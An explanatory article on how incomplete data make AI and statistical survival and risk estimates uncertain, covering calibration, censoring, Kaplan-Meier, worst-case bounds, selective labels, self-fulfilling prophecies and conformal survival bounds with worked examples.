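# Uncertainty in AI survival and risk estimates made from incomplete data

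## What a risk or survival estimate says and where its data can be incomplete

A risk estimate gives the probability that an event, such as death within 30 days, will happen to a person. A survival estimate gives the probability that a person will be alive at a certain time, or how long they can expect to live. Doctors use these estimates to choose treatments and answer patients' and families' questions.

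A system receives the age, blood pressure, oxygen level and a few blood results of a 68-year-old woman in intensive care with pneumonia, and displays "80% chance of surviving 30 days". This means that among 100 patients with the same recorded features, about 80 would be alive after 30 days. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, suggest that doctors explain such estimates to patients in similar terms, beginning "In a group of 100 individuals with the same characteristics as you". They add that this wording already expresses uncertainty, since nobody knows whether the patient will be among the 80.

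Prediction models and language models are the two kinds of system that produce such figures. Researchers build a prediction model by fitting an equation or algorithm to the records of past patients. A language model, the technology behind chatbots, learns from very large amounts of general text and produces a figure as text when someone describes a patient to it.

### The group behind the figure

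A reference class is the group of people a model treats as alike when it assigns a probability. For the woman with pneumonia, it is the patients who share her age, blood pressure and so on. If the developers had also included kidney function, the class would be narrower and her figure would probably be different, even though nothing about her would have changed. The logician John Venn pointed out in 1866 that any individual has indefinitely many attributes and so belongs to indefinitely many classes. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

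Stern (2010), in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, illustrates how risk estimates for the same patient can differ with an example of six patients, three of whom will have the event, here taken to be death. A model sorts them into a high-risk group of three, two of whom die, and a low-risk group of three, one of whom dies. Nine groupings fit this description, because the high-risk group can contain any two of the three who die and any one of the three who live. All nine are equally accurate by the usual measures. Each patient who dies is in the high-risk group in six of the groupings and in the low-risk group in the other three, so accuracy alone cannot determine which risk is the patient's true one.

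Established models can also disagree about real patients. Stern reports a 1995 study in which Lemeshow and colleagues applied two models of death in intensive care, Apache II and MPM II, to 11,320 people. The models performed about equally well, and their estimates differed by one percentage point on average. But for 19.8% of the patients, they differed by more than 20 points. A patient with an 80% chance of survival on one model could have had less than 60% on the other. The models used 12 and 13 risk factors and had only three in common. Lemeshow and colleagues concluded that doctors should not use such models to decide on the care of individuals, but accepted their use for discussing prognosis and for grouping patients in trials.

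People disagree about how much of a problem this is. Stern holds that individuals have no single true risk for a model to find. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, examines nine interpretations of probability and concludes that individual risk is still a "highly problematic" concept, but that people can use it in practice if they know the pitfalls. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) denies that there is a problem, because one can pick a prediction method whose figures match observed frequencies in the groups one cares about. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) explains that nobody can measure one person's probability, but anyone with enough data can check a model against the average outcome in a large group, and a model that misses this average must be wrong.

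Roth and Tolbert's intermediate position seems the most convincing. They argue that making predictions about many people at once eases the problem but doesn't solve it for any one person. A hospital with thousands of patients can reject bad models, but two models that both passed may still give the woman with pneumonia different figures.

About half of the people with high blood pressure interviewed for *‘People like you?’* doubted that a risk tool could apply to them, and many of these distrusted the phrase "people who are similar to you". Several others pointed to the number of people affected and said they would be among them, rather than reading the figure as a probability.

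### Chance variation and knowledge uncertainty

Two patients with identical features can have different outcomes, so even the best possible model cannot predict every outcome with certainty. Statisticians call this chance variation aleatoric uncertainty. Knowledge uncertainty (epistemic uncertainty) comes from limited data or an unsuitable model, and more knowledge could reduce it.

Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, measured how large knowledge uncertainty can be. They estimated the risk of cancer for 100 women with ovarian tumours, using many models that a competent team might have built. They first varied only the random sample of training patients. With 400 training patients, the middle 95% of a woman's estimates covered 22 percentage points on average. With 10,000, it covered 4 points. They then also varied the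 algorithm, how the measurements were defined and handled, and the hospital that supplied the training data, which gave 59,400 models for each sample size. The average range was then 39 points even with 10,000 training patients. A larger sample reduces the uncertainty that comes from sampling but does little to reduce the uncertainty from these other sources.

Doctors should plan around uncertainty that comes from chance, but respond to uncertainty that comes from limited knowledge by collecting more data or asking a colleague. According to *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (Hekler and Buettner, 2026), most clinical AI systems merge both kinds into one confidence score, so doctors cannot tell which response is appropriate.

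### Probability, interval and confidence

A percentage on a screen can be the probability of the event, one end of an interval around that probability, or a confidence score for the system's answer, and people often confuse the three.

Riley and colleagues show the first two together, using CRASH, an online tool for patients with head injuries. For a hypothetical 54-year-old, the tool gives a 59% risk of death or severe disability within six months, with an interval from 47.7% to 69.3%. The interval indicates how much the estimate might have differed if the developers had studied a different sample of patients from the same population.

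A confidence figure is any number a system attaches to its output to show how certain that output is. With language models, it often means the probability that the answer is correct. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) point out in *Evaluating language models as risk scores* that most tests of these models use questions with one right answer. On such questions, a model that has the necessary information should report close to 100% confidence. But the available facts do not settle whether a given patient will survive, so the best possible answer may well be 60%. A chatbot could therefore put a patient's chance of survival at 80% and its confidence in that estimate at 95% without contradicting itself. Testing is needed to establish whether the 95% is meaningful.

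An estimate near 50% can be better supported by data than one near 100%. For example, if a hospital has records of 10,000 patients just like Mr A, and 5,000 of them died, his estimated risk of death is 50%, with a 95% interval of about 49% to 51%. More records of the same kind would hardly change this estimate, even though 50% may sound like a guess. Mr B has a rare condition, and the records contain only 20 patients like him, of whom 19 survived. His estimated chance of survival is 95%, but the 95% interval runs from about 75% to almost 100%, and one more death among the 20 would have lowered the estimate to 90%.

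Riley and colleagues found the same contrast in real data on deaths within 30 days of a heart attack. They built one model from 40,830 patients and another from a random 500 of them. In the model built from 500 patients, one person's estimated risk was 24%, with an interval from about 8% to 58%.

Accounting for this uncertainty can also change the estimate itself. In another of their examples, a man would choose a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 5%, his decision threshold. The fitted equation gives 5.1%, but averaging over all the values that the data make plausible gives 4.7%, so he would not choose a biopsy.

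### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 20% of the people given a 20% risk have the event. The table shows two invented models, each of which assigns each risk level to ten people.

| Stated risk of death | People | Deaths with a calibrated model | Deaths with a model that is too extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
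| 10% | 10 | 1 | 3 |
| 30% | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| 50% | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 70% | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| 90% | 10 | 9 | 7 |

Both models correctly predict 25 deaths among the 50 people, but the model in the last column understates the low risks and overstates the high ones. In practice, ten people per risk level would be far too few to judge a model. Even if the true risk were 10%, three or more people in a group of ten would die about 7% of the time by chance. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without it.

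Discrimination is how well a model ranks people who have the event above those who do not. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). When the event is death, the AUC is the probability that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who lived. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

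A model can have either property without the other. If 20% of all patients die and a model gives everyone a risk of 20%, it is perfectly calibrated, as Cruz and colleagues note, but it can't distinguish patients at higher risk from those at lower risk. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the opposite case by imagining that every probability from ADNEX, a model for ovarian tumours, is divided by 100. The order of the patients, and therefore the AUC, would stay the same, but even a woman who almost certainly has cancer would appear safe. The real ADNEX also underestimates risk, though less severely. In a validation study of 894 women, its AUC was high, at 0.91, but there were 23% more cancers than it had predicted.

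Poor calibration affects who gets treated. The 2019 article compares two models of heart disease risk that other researchers had checked on two million people in the United Kingdom. Their AUCs were nearly identical, at 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but QRISK2 was well calibrated and NICE Framingham overestimated risk. With a decision threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and NICE Framingham would select 206. AUC alone would slightly favor NICE Framingham, the worse model for deciding whom to treat. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk scores in heart surgery, reports that appraisals of machine learning models in medicine have repeatedly found that studies omit calibration more often than any other performance measure.

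Language models can also do well on one measure and worse on another. In *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators*, Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol written descriptions of cancer patients. They compared its survival estimates with those of random survival forests, prediction models they had fitted to each cancer and dataset. For prostate cancer in MSK-CHORD, a public dataset, the language model's average error in survival time was 5.5 years and the fitted model's was 6.6. But the language model ranked the patients less accurately, scoring 0.75 against 0.82 on the c-index, a version of the AUC for survival times. Its ranking was worse for every cancer type in both datasets. Both models' average errors for prostate cancer, at more than five years, are also large for someone making plans.

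### Expected calibration error

Researchers often summarise calibration in one number, the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort people into groups, or bins, by stated risk, take the gap between the average stated risk and the observed event rate in each bin, and average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert o_b - p_b \rvert$$

Here *B* is the number of bins, *n_b* the number of people in bin *b*, *N* the total number of people, *o_b* the observed event rate in the bin and *p_b* the average stated risk. *TCE* (2023), which proposes an alternative measure, credits the ECE to a 2015 paper by Naeini and colleagues.

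Suppose a model assesses 100 patients. It gives 60 of them an average risk of death of 10%, and 12 of them (20%) die. It gives the other 40 an average risk of 80%, and 24 of them (60%) die. The gaps between predicted and observed risk are 0.10 and 0.20. The expected calibration error (ECE) weights each gap by the group's share of patients, so it is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.14.

If all 100 patients are put into a single bin, the average stated risk is 38% and the observed rate is 36%. The ECE falls to 0.02, although the model has not changed, because the underestimates and overestimates cancel out. Because the ECE depends on grouping in this way, the 2024 guidance recommends a calibration plot over the ECE. The plot shows the observed rate at each level of stated risk. In *Understanding Model Calibration*, Pavlovic (2025) notes that the ECE is still widely used despite arguments against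 it in several works, and suggests that it may be easy and good enough for most purposes.

### Where the data can be incomplete

Some of the person's own measurements may be missing because a laboratory never ran a test or a doctor didn't record the result. In the ovarian tumour data of Barreñada and colleagues, 31% of patients had no value for the blood marker CA125, and whether a patient had one was related to how the tumour looked on ultrasound. A prediction model needs a value, so developers often use imputation, which infers plausible values from the data that are present. A language model, however, can answer using only what the description of the patient includes.

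The effect of missing data depends on which facts are missing. When Zambrano Chaves and colleagues gave the language model full descriptions of lung cancer patients in MSK-CHORD, its average error was 2.35 years. The error was 2.39 years when the model was given only the stage and progression of the disease, and 3.00 years when it was given only the treatments.

The uncertainty from a missing measurement can be of either kind. Cruz and colleagues observe that the fewer features a model receives, the less certain the outcome is. This extra spread in outcomes is chance variation for a model that will never receive the missing test result, but knowledge uncertainty for a doctor who could still order the test.

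The outcomes in training records are often incomplete because many patients are still alive when a study ends, or they move away and nobody knows what happened to them. Statisticians call this censoring, and they know only that the person had not had the event when observation stopped. Censoring makes models harder to build and to check. In one of the two datasets that Zambrano Chaves and colleagues used, more than half of the breast cancer patients were still alive at 20 years, so the average error the researchers could calculate for that group is probably lower than the true one.

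Riley and colleagues warn that estimates are less certain for people with unusual combinations of features, because the training data include few others like them. They cite a model that estimates whether patients will need urgent care after chemotherapy. Its estimates were more uncertain for Black patients than for patients from other ethnic groups.

The records may also come from a different setting than the one where the model is used. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) describes a model of death in intensive care that at first greatly overestimated risk, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.17 to 0.19. Recalibration reduced the ECE to between 0.010 and 0.015 on test patients from the same database. On patients from a separate database, the recalibrated model had a calibration slope of 0.72. A slope of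 1 means that estimates have the right spread, while 0.72 means that the model's high risks were too high and its low risks too low. The developers concluded that anyone using the model in a new setting would first have to recalibrate it on patients from that setting.

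## Statistical theory: what unknown outcomes do to a survival estimate

A hospital has admitted 100 patients with the same illness and wants to know their risk of dying in hospital. So far, 60 have gone home, 20 have died and 20 are still on the ward.

The simplest approach is to leave out the 20 patients still on the ward and divide the 20 deaths by the other 80 patients, which gives a risk of 25%. But the patients on the ward will eventually go home or die. If they all go home, 20 of the 100 will have died, and if they all die, 40 will have. From these data alone, the risk could be anywhere from 20% to 40%. Some early Covid-19 models left out patients who were still in hospital and had the same problem.

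Suppose the hospital has 10,000 patients in the same proportions. The estimate is still 25%, but its usual 95% interval, which was roughly 16% to 34% with 100 patients, narrows to about 24% to 26%. A fifth of the outcomes are still unknown, so the true risk could be anywhere from 20% to 40%. Anyone who reads "25% (24% to 26%)" will think the figure is well established, although the true risk could be 35%. This is the main way large amounts of data produce false precision. The interval covers only the error from having a limited number of patients, which with 10,000 patients is small compared with the possible error from the unknown outcomes.

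Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, calls the first kind of error statistical imprecision and the second an identification problem. Statistical imprecision disappears as the sample grows, but an identification problem remains because each new batch of patients brings new missing outcomes. Only better data can help, and here that means waiting until the 20 patients leave the ward.

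### Worst-case bounds

The range from 20% to 40% comes from splitting the risk into a part the data reveal and a part they don't:

$$P(\text{death}) = P(\text{death}\mid\text{known})\,P(\text{known}) + P(\text{death}\mid\text{unknown})\,P(\text{unknown})$$

For the 100 patients, the risk of death is 0.25 × 0.8 + *q* × 0.2, where *q* is the share of the patients on the ward who will die. The records supply every number except *q*, which must lie between 0 and 1, so the risk must lie between 0.20 and 0.40. The width of this range always equals the share of missing outcomes. Manski proposed bounds of this type in 1989. His example, which *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) repeats, was the probability that a homeless person has a home six months later, when researchers cannot find everyone again.

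Leaving out the patients on the ward amounts to setting *q* at 25%, the rate among the other 80. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random". Manski argues that it is rarely credible, except in ideal randomised experiments where everyone follows the assigned treatment and nobody drops out. It is hard to defend for the hospital, where it isn't obvious whether 25% is too high or too low. Patients still on the ward are probably sicker than those who have gone home, but they have also outlived those who died in the first few days.

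Worst-case bounds are often criticized as too wide to use. The statistician William Cochran helped propose a similar worst-case analysis for surveys in 1954, but by 1977 he thought the resulting values were too large to be useful. Manski replies that researchers who get a wide range should accept that they can't draw conclusions as strong as they would like. He adds that people who disagree about the missing data can still agree on the bounds. A range of 20% to 40% is of limited help to a family, but it is what the hospital knows without further assumptions. If only 3% of outcomes were missing, the range would be just 3 points wide.

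Sensitivity analysis is a compromise between choosing one value of *q* and allowing all of them. The analyst shows how the answer changes with *q*. If half of the patients on the ward die, the overall risk is 30%, and if three quarters die, it is 35%. If the doctors would change the treatment at a risk of 30%, they only need to judge whether more than half of the patients on the ward are likely to die. A doctor who knows those patients may well have an informed opinion about that.

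*Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* (2024) takes another approach, varying how many outcomes could be missing for reasons related to the outcomes themselves. In a simplified version for the hospital, the doctors might accept that ten of the 20 missing patients will die at the usual rate of 25% and assume nothing about the other ten. The range then narrows to between 22.5% and 32.5%.

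### Censoring and the Kaplan-Meier estimate

Most survival studies ask how long people live, and they follow some people for longer than others. Even a censored patient, who was still alive when observation stopped, provides information. Someone who left after eight months certainly survived the first eight. The Kaplan-Meier estimate, which dates from 1958, uses this information by splitting survival into steps. At each death, it takes the patients who are still under observation and calculates the share who survive that step. It then multiplies the shares together:

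$$\hat S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

Here *d_i* is the number of deaths at time *t_i*, and *n_i* is the number of patients under observation just before that time. The table shows an invented 12-month study of ten patients.

| Month | Observed just before | Deaths | Share surviving this step | Estimated survival so far | Left before the next death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
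| 2 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 90% | 1 |
| 5 | 8 | 2 | 6/8 | 67.5% | 2 |
| 9 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 50.6% | 0 |

At 12 months, three of ten patients are known to be alive, four have died and three have left the study. The Kaplan-Meier estimate of 12-month survival is about 51%. Dropping the three who left would give 43% (three survivors out of seven), but would ignore the months when they were known to be alive.

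However, the method assumes that the three who left had the same chances as the patients who stayed. It gives the one who left after month 2 a 56% chance of reaching month 12, and the two who left after month 5 a 75% chance each, so together they count as about 2.06 survivors. Adding the three known survivors and dividing by ten gives the 51%. The true figure would be 30% if the three had left because they were too ill to travel and had all died by month 12, or 60% if they had all moved away for new jobs and survived.

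The assumption is sometimes plainly false. If the hospital with 100 patients counted discharged patients as censored, the Kaplan-Meier method would assume that people who had recovered were as likely to die in hospital as people who were still ill there.

Candès, Lei and Ren (2021) note in *Conformalized Survival Analysis* that the Kaplan-Meier method also needs enough deaths in every group to which it is applied, so it can't give separate estimates for many combinations of age, diagnosis and test results. For such estimates, researchers often use the Cox model, which takes a death rate over time that all patients share and multiplies it by a factor that depends on the patient's features. Newer versions calculate this factor with a neural network. Jain, Zhang and Bates (2026) report in *Isotonic Survival Regression* that these versions are often poorly calibrated, and propose a correction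 that keeps the ranking of patients. Their correction still assumes that, among people with the same recorded features, those who leave have the same prospects as those who stay.

### Why the data cannot test the assumption

Statisticians call this assumption independent censoring. Its weaker form requires only that survival time and the time observation stops be unrelated among patients with the same recorded features. It fails when something unrecorded affects both. Komiyama and Matsuda (2026), in *Partial Identification of Survival Prediction Performance under Dependent Right Censoring*, give the example of a decline in health that makes a patient more likely both to drop out and to die soon.

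No analysis of the records can detect this. The invented study's records would be identical whether the three patients who left all died the next day or all lived for another ten years. Anastasios Tsiatis proved the general result in 1975, and *Bounds for the regression parameters in dependently censored survival models* (2025) suggests that research on dependent censoring may have begun with his proof. *How real is the random censorship model in medical studies?* (2017) remarks that no statistical test of independence exists, "nor could there be one".

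The same 2017 paper treats the consequences as fairly minor, because patients usually join medical studies at random dates and the studies end on a fixed date. How long a patient could be followed then depends on when they joined, which should have little to do with how ill they were. This argument works well for patients who are still being followed when the study ends, but it doesn't cover patients who drop out. Candès and colleagues add that it can fail even for patients followed to the end if a new treatment becomes available partway through, since patients who join later may do better.

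Komiyama and Matsuda show how badly a false assumption can distort the evaluation of survival models. A common measure of a model's accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability of survival and the outcome, which is 1 if the patient survives and 0 if the patient dies. If a model gives a patient an 80% chance of surviving a year, the patient adds 0.04 to the total by surviving and 0.64 by dying. If the patient drops out after six months, nobody knows which number to use. A patient with a predicted chance of 50% adds 0.25 either way, so losing that patient adds no uncertainty to the score. The uncertainty about a model's accuracy is therefore greatest when the model made confident predictions about patients who later dropped out.

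Researchers usually deal with this by giving extra weight to people whose outcomes are known. If half of the patients like Mrs B left early, Mrs B counts twice. This again assumes that the patients who left were also like her in ways the records don't show.

Komiyama and Matsuda simulated patients, so they knew the true survival times, and tested whether the usual 95% interval contained the model's true score, averaged over the follow-up period. When censoring was independent, it did so in 93% to 96% of the simulations. In the worst of their 15 scenarios, dropout was strongly related to survival time and 30% of patients left early. The interval then contained the true score 64% of the time with 250 patients, 38% with 500 and 12% with 1,000. The error was small, about 0.01 on a true score of 0.15, but it hardly changed with the sample size, so larger samples narrowed the interval around the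 wrong value. Coverage stayed above 92% in the scenarios where dropout had a mild positive relationship with survival time, but an analyst with real data can't tell which scenario applies.

Their alternative is a worst-case range for the score. In the same scenario, it ran from 0.13 to 0.20 and didn't narrow with more patients. They also applied the method to three real data sets to test whether the usual ranking of the models held without the assumption. It held only for data on early mortgage repayment, which had little censoring. For the other two, the observed data alone couldn't support the ranking.

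Worst-case bounds on average survival time also need a limit on how long patients might survive. A patient who drops out could live for decades, so without a limit the upper bound may be too high to be useful. *Assessing the robustness of heterogeneous treatment effects in survival analysis* (2025), which deals with how much a treatment extends life, has the user supply the longest time that a patient could be expected to live after dropping out. Another solution is to count survival only up to a fixed limit, such as the five years used in the United Kingdom's score for allocating livers.

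### Outcomes that decisions hide

The hospital can learn the outcomes of the patients on the ward by waiting. In other cases, a decision prevents anyone from ever seeing the outcome. Courts can observe whether people reoffend only if a judge releases them. Suppose judges release 70 of 100 defendants and 14 of these reoffend. The rate among those released is 20%, but if the judges had released everyone, the rate could have been anywhere from 14% (if none of the other 30 reoffended) to 44% (if all of them did). Judges presumably try to detain the people most likely to reoffend, so there is little reason to assume the released and detained groups are alike.

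Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025), in *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*, give bank loans as another example, since a bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Their study is about patients in a coma after cardiac arrest. When doctors see no realistic chance that a patient will wake up, families often agree to withdraw life support. The patient then dies, and nobody can find out whether the doctors were right. Of 2,676 patients at one American medical centre, 1,650 died this way.

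A model that predicts recovery has to handle these 1,650 patients in some way, and Schoeffer and colleagues built ten models that differed only in how they did so. Some used the opinions of 38 specialists, who had reviewed many of the cases and estimated each patient's chances if life support had continued. The table compares four of the models. The last column gives the share of patients withdrawn from life support whose predicted chance of recovery was 1% or less, a threshold doctors often use when deciding whether to continue it.

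| Treatment of patients withdrawn from life support | AUC on patients with known outcomes | Share predicted to have a chance of 1% or less |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.925 | 30.1% |
| Assume none would have recovered | 0.925 | 52.0% |
| Copy the outcome of the most similar patient with a known outcome | 0.924 | 23.4% |
| Use the most optimistic expert's estimate | 0.926 | 0.6% |

The four models are equally good by the usual test, but one model's estimates would support withdrawal for half of these patients and another's for almost none. The models also ranked the patients' chances differently, so shifting all the probabilities up or down wouldn't reconcile them. For 323 patients, at least one of the ten models gave a chance of 1% or less and another gave more than 10%.

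According to Schoeffer and colleagues, medical researchers very often assume that every withdrawal was correct. But a hospital that wants a model to improve on past decisions can hardly build it by assuming they were all correct.

*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether expert estimates could substitute for unknown outcomes. Of 2,497 cardiac arrest patients, 1,429 had no usable outcome because doctors had limited treatment or something else, such as organ failure, had intervened. A neural network trained only on patients with known outcomes had an AUC of 0.882. For the other patients, its predictions differed from the experts' average estimate by 41 percentage points and were generally much more optimistic. A version trained to agree closely with the experts had almost the same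 AUC (0.884) and differed from them by only 5 points. But on the patients with known outcomes, its Brier score was 0.407, worse than the first version's 0.116 and worse than giving everyone a 50% chance.

The experts were also guessing, and they had learned their trade in hospitals where patients like these rarely get the chance to recover, so we can't conclude that they were right and the first model wrong. The two studies share an author, Jonathan Elmer, and each covers a single centre, so they don't independently confirm each other. They do establish that a high AUC on patients with known outcomes is almost no guide to how reliable a model's probabilities are for the rest.

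### Predictions that make themselves come true

Once a hospital uses a model, the model's predictions can affect the outcomes. If a model predicts that a patient in a coma will die, and the doctors withdraw life support for that reason, the patient dies and the prediction counts as correct.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out when this happens in a simple setting. There is one treatment, one feature that divides patients into two groups, and a past policy of treating either everyone or no one. The hospital then starts to treat only patients whose predicted probability is above a threshold. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after the hospital starts using it, and harmful if one of the groups does worse than before.

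The main example is radiotherapy for people with advanced cancer. A hospital wants to spare patients the side effects when they have little time left, so it builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these patients had benefited most from it.

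A hypothetical example shows the effect on the AUC. Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 70 patients in the first group and 50 in the second survive six months, and the model's AUC is about 0.60. Without radiotherapy, survival in the first group is unchanged, but only 30 patients in the second group survive. Under the new policy, 20 more people die, and the AUC rises to 0.70 because the difference in survival between the groups is larger. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model had improved.

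The AUC can also fall when a model helps patients. If doctors give the most effective care to the patients at highest risk, more of them survive and the groups' outcomes become more alike. The hospital might then abandon a model that was saving lives. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found that harmful self-fulfilling models did not require extreme treatment effects, and that the AUC could rise by more than 0.1. They acknowledge that their setting, with only two groups and a uniform past policy, is much simpler than real practice. Their example still shows that good accuracy after deployment doesn't prove that a model is safe.

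Checking calibration helps only partly. In the invented example, the model predicted 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and only 30% now survive, so the hospital could notice that something had changed. But calibration also gets worse when a model helps patients. If patients with a predicted 30% risk of a heart attack receive a drug and only 20% have one, the model appears to overestimate risk. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that, in their setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after deployment has either not changed anyone's treatment or changed it only where treatment makes no difference. Refitting the model to the new data could make matters worse. It would then predict 30% survival for the patients with fast-growing tumours, which would be correct for as long as the hospital kept withholding radiotherapy from them.

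A survival estimate therefore depends on the treatment that past patients received. An 80% chance of surviving 30 days applies if the patient gets similar care, and a doctor can't infer from it what would happen under a different plan. According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, the best test is a trial that randomly assigns which doctors can see the model's predictions and compares how the two groups' patients fare. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of predictions that influence what they predict, includes their proposal that developers design and validate medical models for their ability to improve patients' health as well as for accuracy.

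### A lower bound on survival time

Conformal methods take a different approach to uncertainty. Instead of relying on a model to be right, they measure how wrong it was on patients it hadn't seen and adjust its output accordingly. Candès and colleagues extended the idea to censored data. Their method gives each patient a lower bound on survival time, such as "at least 11 months", and aims for bounds that hold for at least 90% of patients. It works as follows:

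1. Split the patient records at random into a training set and a calibration set.
2. Fit any survival model to the training set. For each patient, use it to estimate a time that the patient has a 90% chance of outliving. This is the first guess.
3. Choose a cutoff, such as 24 months. Keep only the calibration patients who joined early enough for the study to follow them that long, including those who died sooner. Record anyone who lived longer than 24 months as 24. Every remaining patient now has a known value.
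4. Calculate how far each first guess was too high. If the guess was 14 months and the patient died after 9, it was 5 months too high.
5. Find the error that only 10% of these patients exceed. People with long follow-up may differ from everyone else, so give more weight to those whose features make long follow-up unlikely.
6. Subtract this error from the new patient's first guess. If the guess is 14 months and the error is 3, the lower bound is 11 months. The bound can never be higher than the cutoff.

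A cruder method would assume that each patient died when last seen. The lower bounds would be valid, since nobody dies before they were last seen alive, but they could be far too low. In one of the paper's examples, patients leave the study at the same rate as they die, and the bound is half of what it should be.

The guarantee applies to patients on average. If 90 of 100 patients have a common disease and ten have a rare one, the bounds could hold for all 90 and fail for all ten, and the guarantee would still be met. "90% certain to live at least 11 months" is therefore not a statement about an individual patient's case, though a patient who hears it will naturally take it as one. Candès and colleagues proved that no method can do much better without further assumptions, because a bound guaranteed to hold with 90% probability for patients with any given set of features would have to be zero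 at least 90% of the time. A guarantee for each of a few large groups, such as men and women, is possible.

A low bound is also ambiguous. As Candès and colleagues point out, it can mean either that the patient is at high risk or that the data contain few similar patients.

The method assumes that new patients come from the same population as the old ones. Researchers must also know how long they could have followed each patient, including those who died, and censoring must be independent of survival among people with the same recorded features. If censoring is also unrelated to those features, the guarantee is exact for any number of patients. Otherwise the guarantee is approximate and depends on a good estimate of either the censoring or the survival times.

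Candès and colleagues tried the method on 14,861 people in the UK Biobank who had tested positive for Covid-19, of whom 484 had died of it. They aimed for lower bounds on survival time that would hold 99% of the time, and they set the cutoff at 14 days, so no one could receive a bound above 14 days. Because most of the people were still alive, the researchers couldn't measure exactly how often the bounds held. Instead, they calculated the lowest and highest that rate could be, and both were close to 99%.

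Later work relaxed some of the requirements. *Conformalized survival analysis with adaptive cutoffs* (Gui, Hore and colleagues, 2022) lets the cutoff vary with the patient's features. *History-Aware Conformal Prediction Sets for Censored Time-to-Event Outcomes* (Wang, Levis and colleagues, 2026) reviews several methods from 2025 for the common case where researchers don't know how long they could have followed the patients who died. For example, Sesia and Svetnik fill in the missing follow-up times, while Davidov and colleagues use weights. Other 2025 methods give an upper limit as well as a lower one.

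Wang and colleagues think a more practical weakness of these methods is that they use only what was known about a patient at the start. In two standard simulations, the 90% lower bounds were close to zero even when the researchers used the true distribution of survival times. Such a bound is valid but gives a patient almost no information. No amount of extra data of the same kind would improve it, because patients' features at the start are poor predictors of how long they will live.

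Their own method makes a new prediction at a later date, such as one year after diagnosis, for the people who are still alive, using everything recorded in the meantime. It tests ranges of increasing width and keeps the narrowest that would have contained the survival times of 90% of earlier patients who were alive at that point, after weighting for censoring. In simulations, the typical range was up to 75% narrower than with older methods. In two public data sets, it was 9% to 60% narrower for predictions made at year five.

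The new method lets dropout depend on a patient's recorded history, which is more realistic than letting it depend only on the starting features. But it can't account for a decline in health that nobody recorded. It also requires every patient to have had some chance of being followed until death, which isn't true if a study stops after ten years and some patients live longer.

Candès and colleagues describe a version that avoids the most doubtful of these assumptions. It corrects only for follow-up cut short by the end of the study, where independence is usually plausible, and treats patients who drop out as if they had died on the day they were last seen. This makes the bound lower and less precise, but it holds whatever the reason they left.

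## Simulation studies: how far one patient's estimate can move

A man arrives at hospital with a serious infection, and a model is about to estimate his risk of dying within 30 days. Nobody has measured his lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. If his lactate is normal, his risk is 8%, and if it is high, his risk is 40%. Among earlier patients with the same recorded features, 70% had normal lactate. His risk estimate is the average of the two figures, weighted by how likely each one is:

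$$0.7 \times 8\% + 0.3 \times 40\% = 17.6\%$$

Once his lactate is measured, his estimated risk of death will move to 8% if the level is normal or 40% if it is high. Until then, 17.6% is correct for patients in his position. Of 100 such patients, about 70 would have normal lactate and 5.6 of them would die on average, while 30 would have high lactate and 12 of them would die.

Suppose a treatment has serious side effects, and doctors set their decision threshold at 10%. This threshold implies that the benefit of treating a patient who would otherwise die is nine times the harm of treating one who would have survived anyway. The table shows scores for three policies, with 9 points added for each treated patient who would otherwise have died and 1 point subtracted for each who would have survived anyway.

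| Policy for 100 patients | Treated, would otherwise die | Treated, would have survived | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treat everybody | 17.6 | 82.4 | 76 |
| Measure lactate and treat if high | 12 | 18 | 90 |

If the decision can't wait, the doctors should treat him, and that choice depends only on the average risk. If the two possible risks were 16% and about 21%, the average would still be 17.6% and treating everybody would still score 76.

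The spread matters if there is time to measure lactate. Measuring it first raises the score from 76 to 90, because the 70 patients with normal lactate avoid a treatment that would do them more harm than good on average. The test is worth ordering if its cost and the delay lower the score by less than 14. With a treatment threshold of 5%, both possible risks would be high enough to treat, so the result couldn't change the decision.

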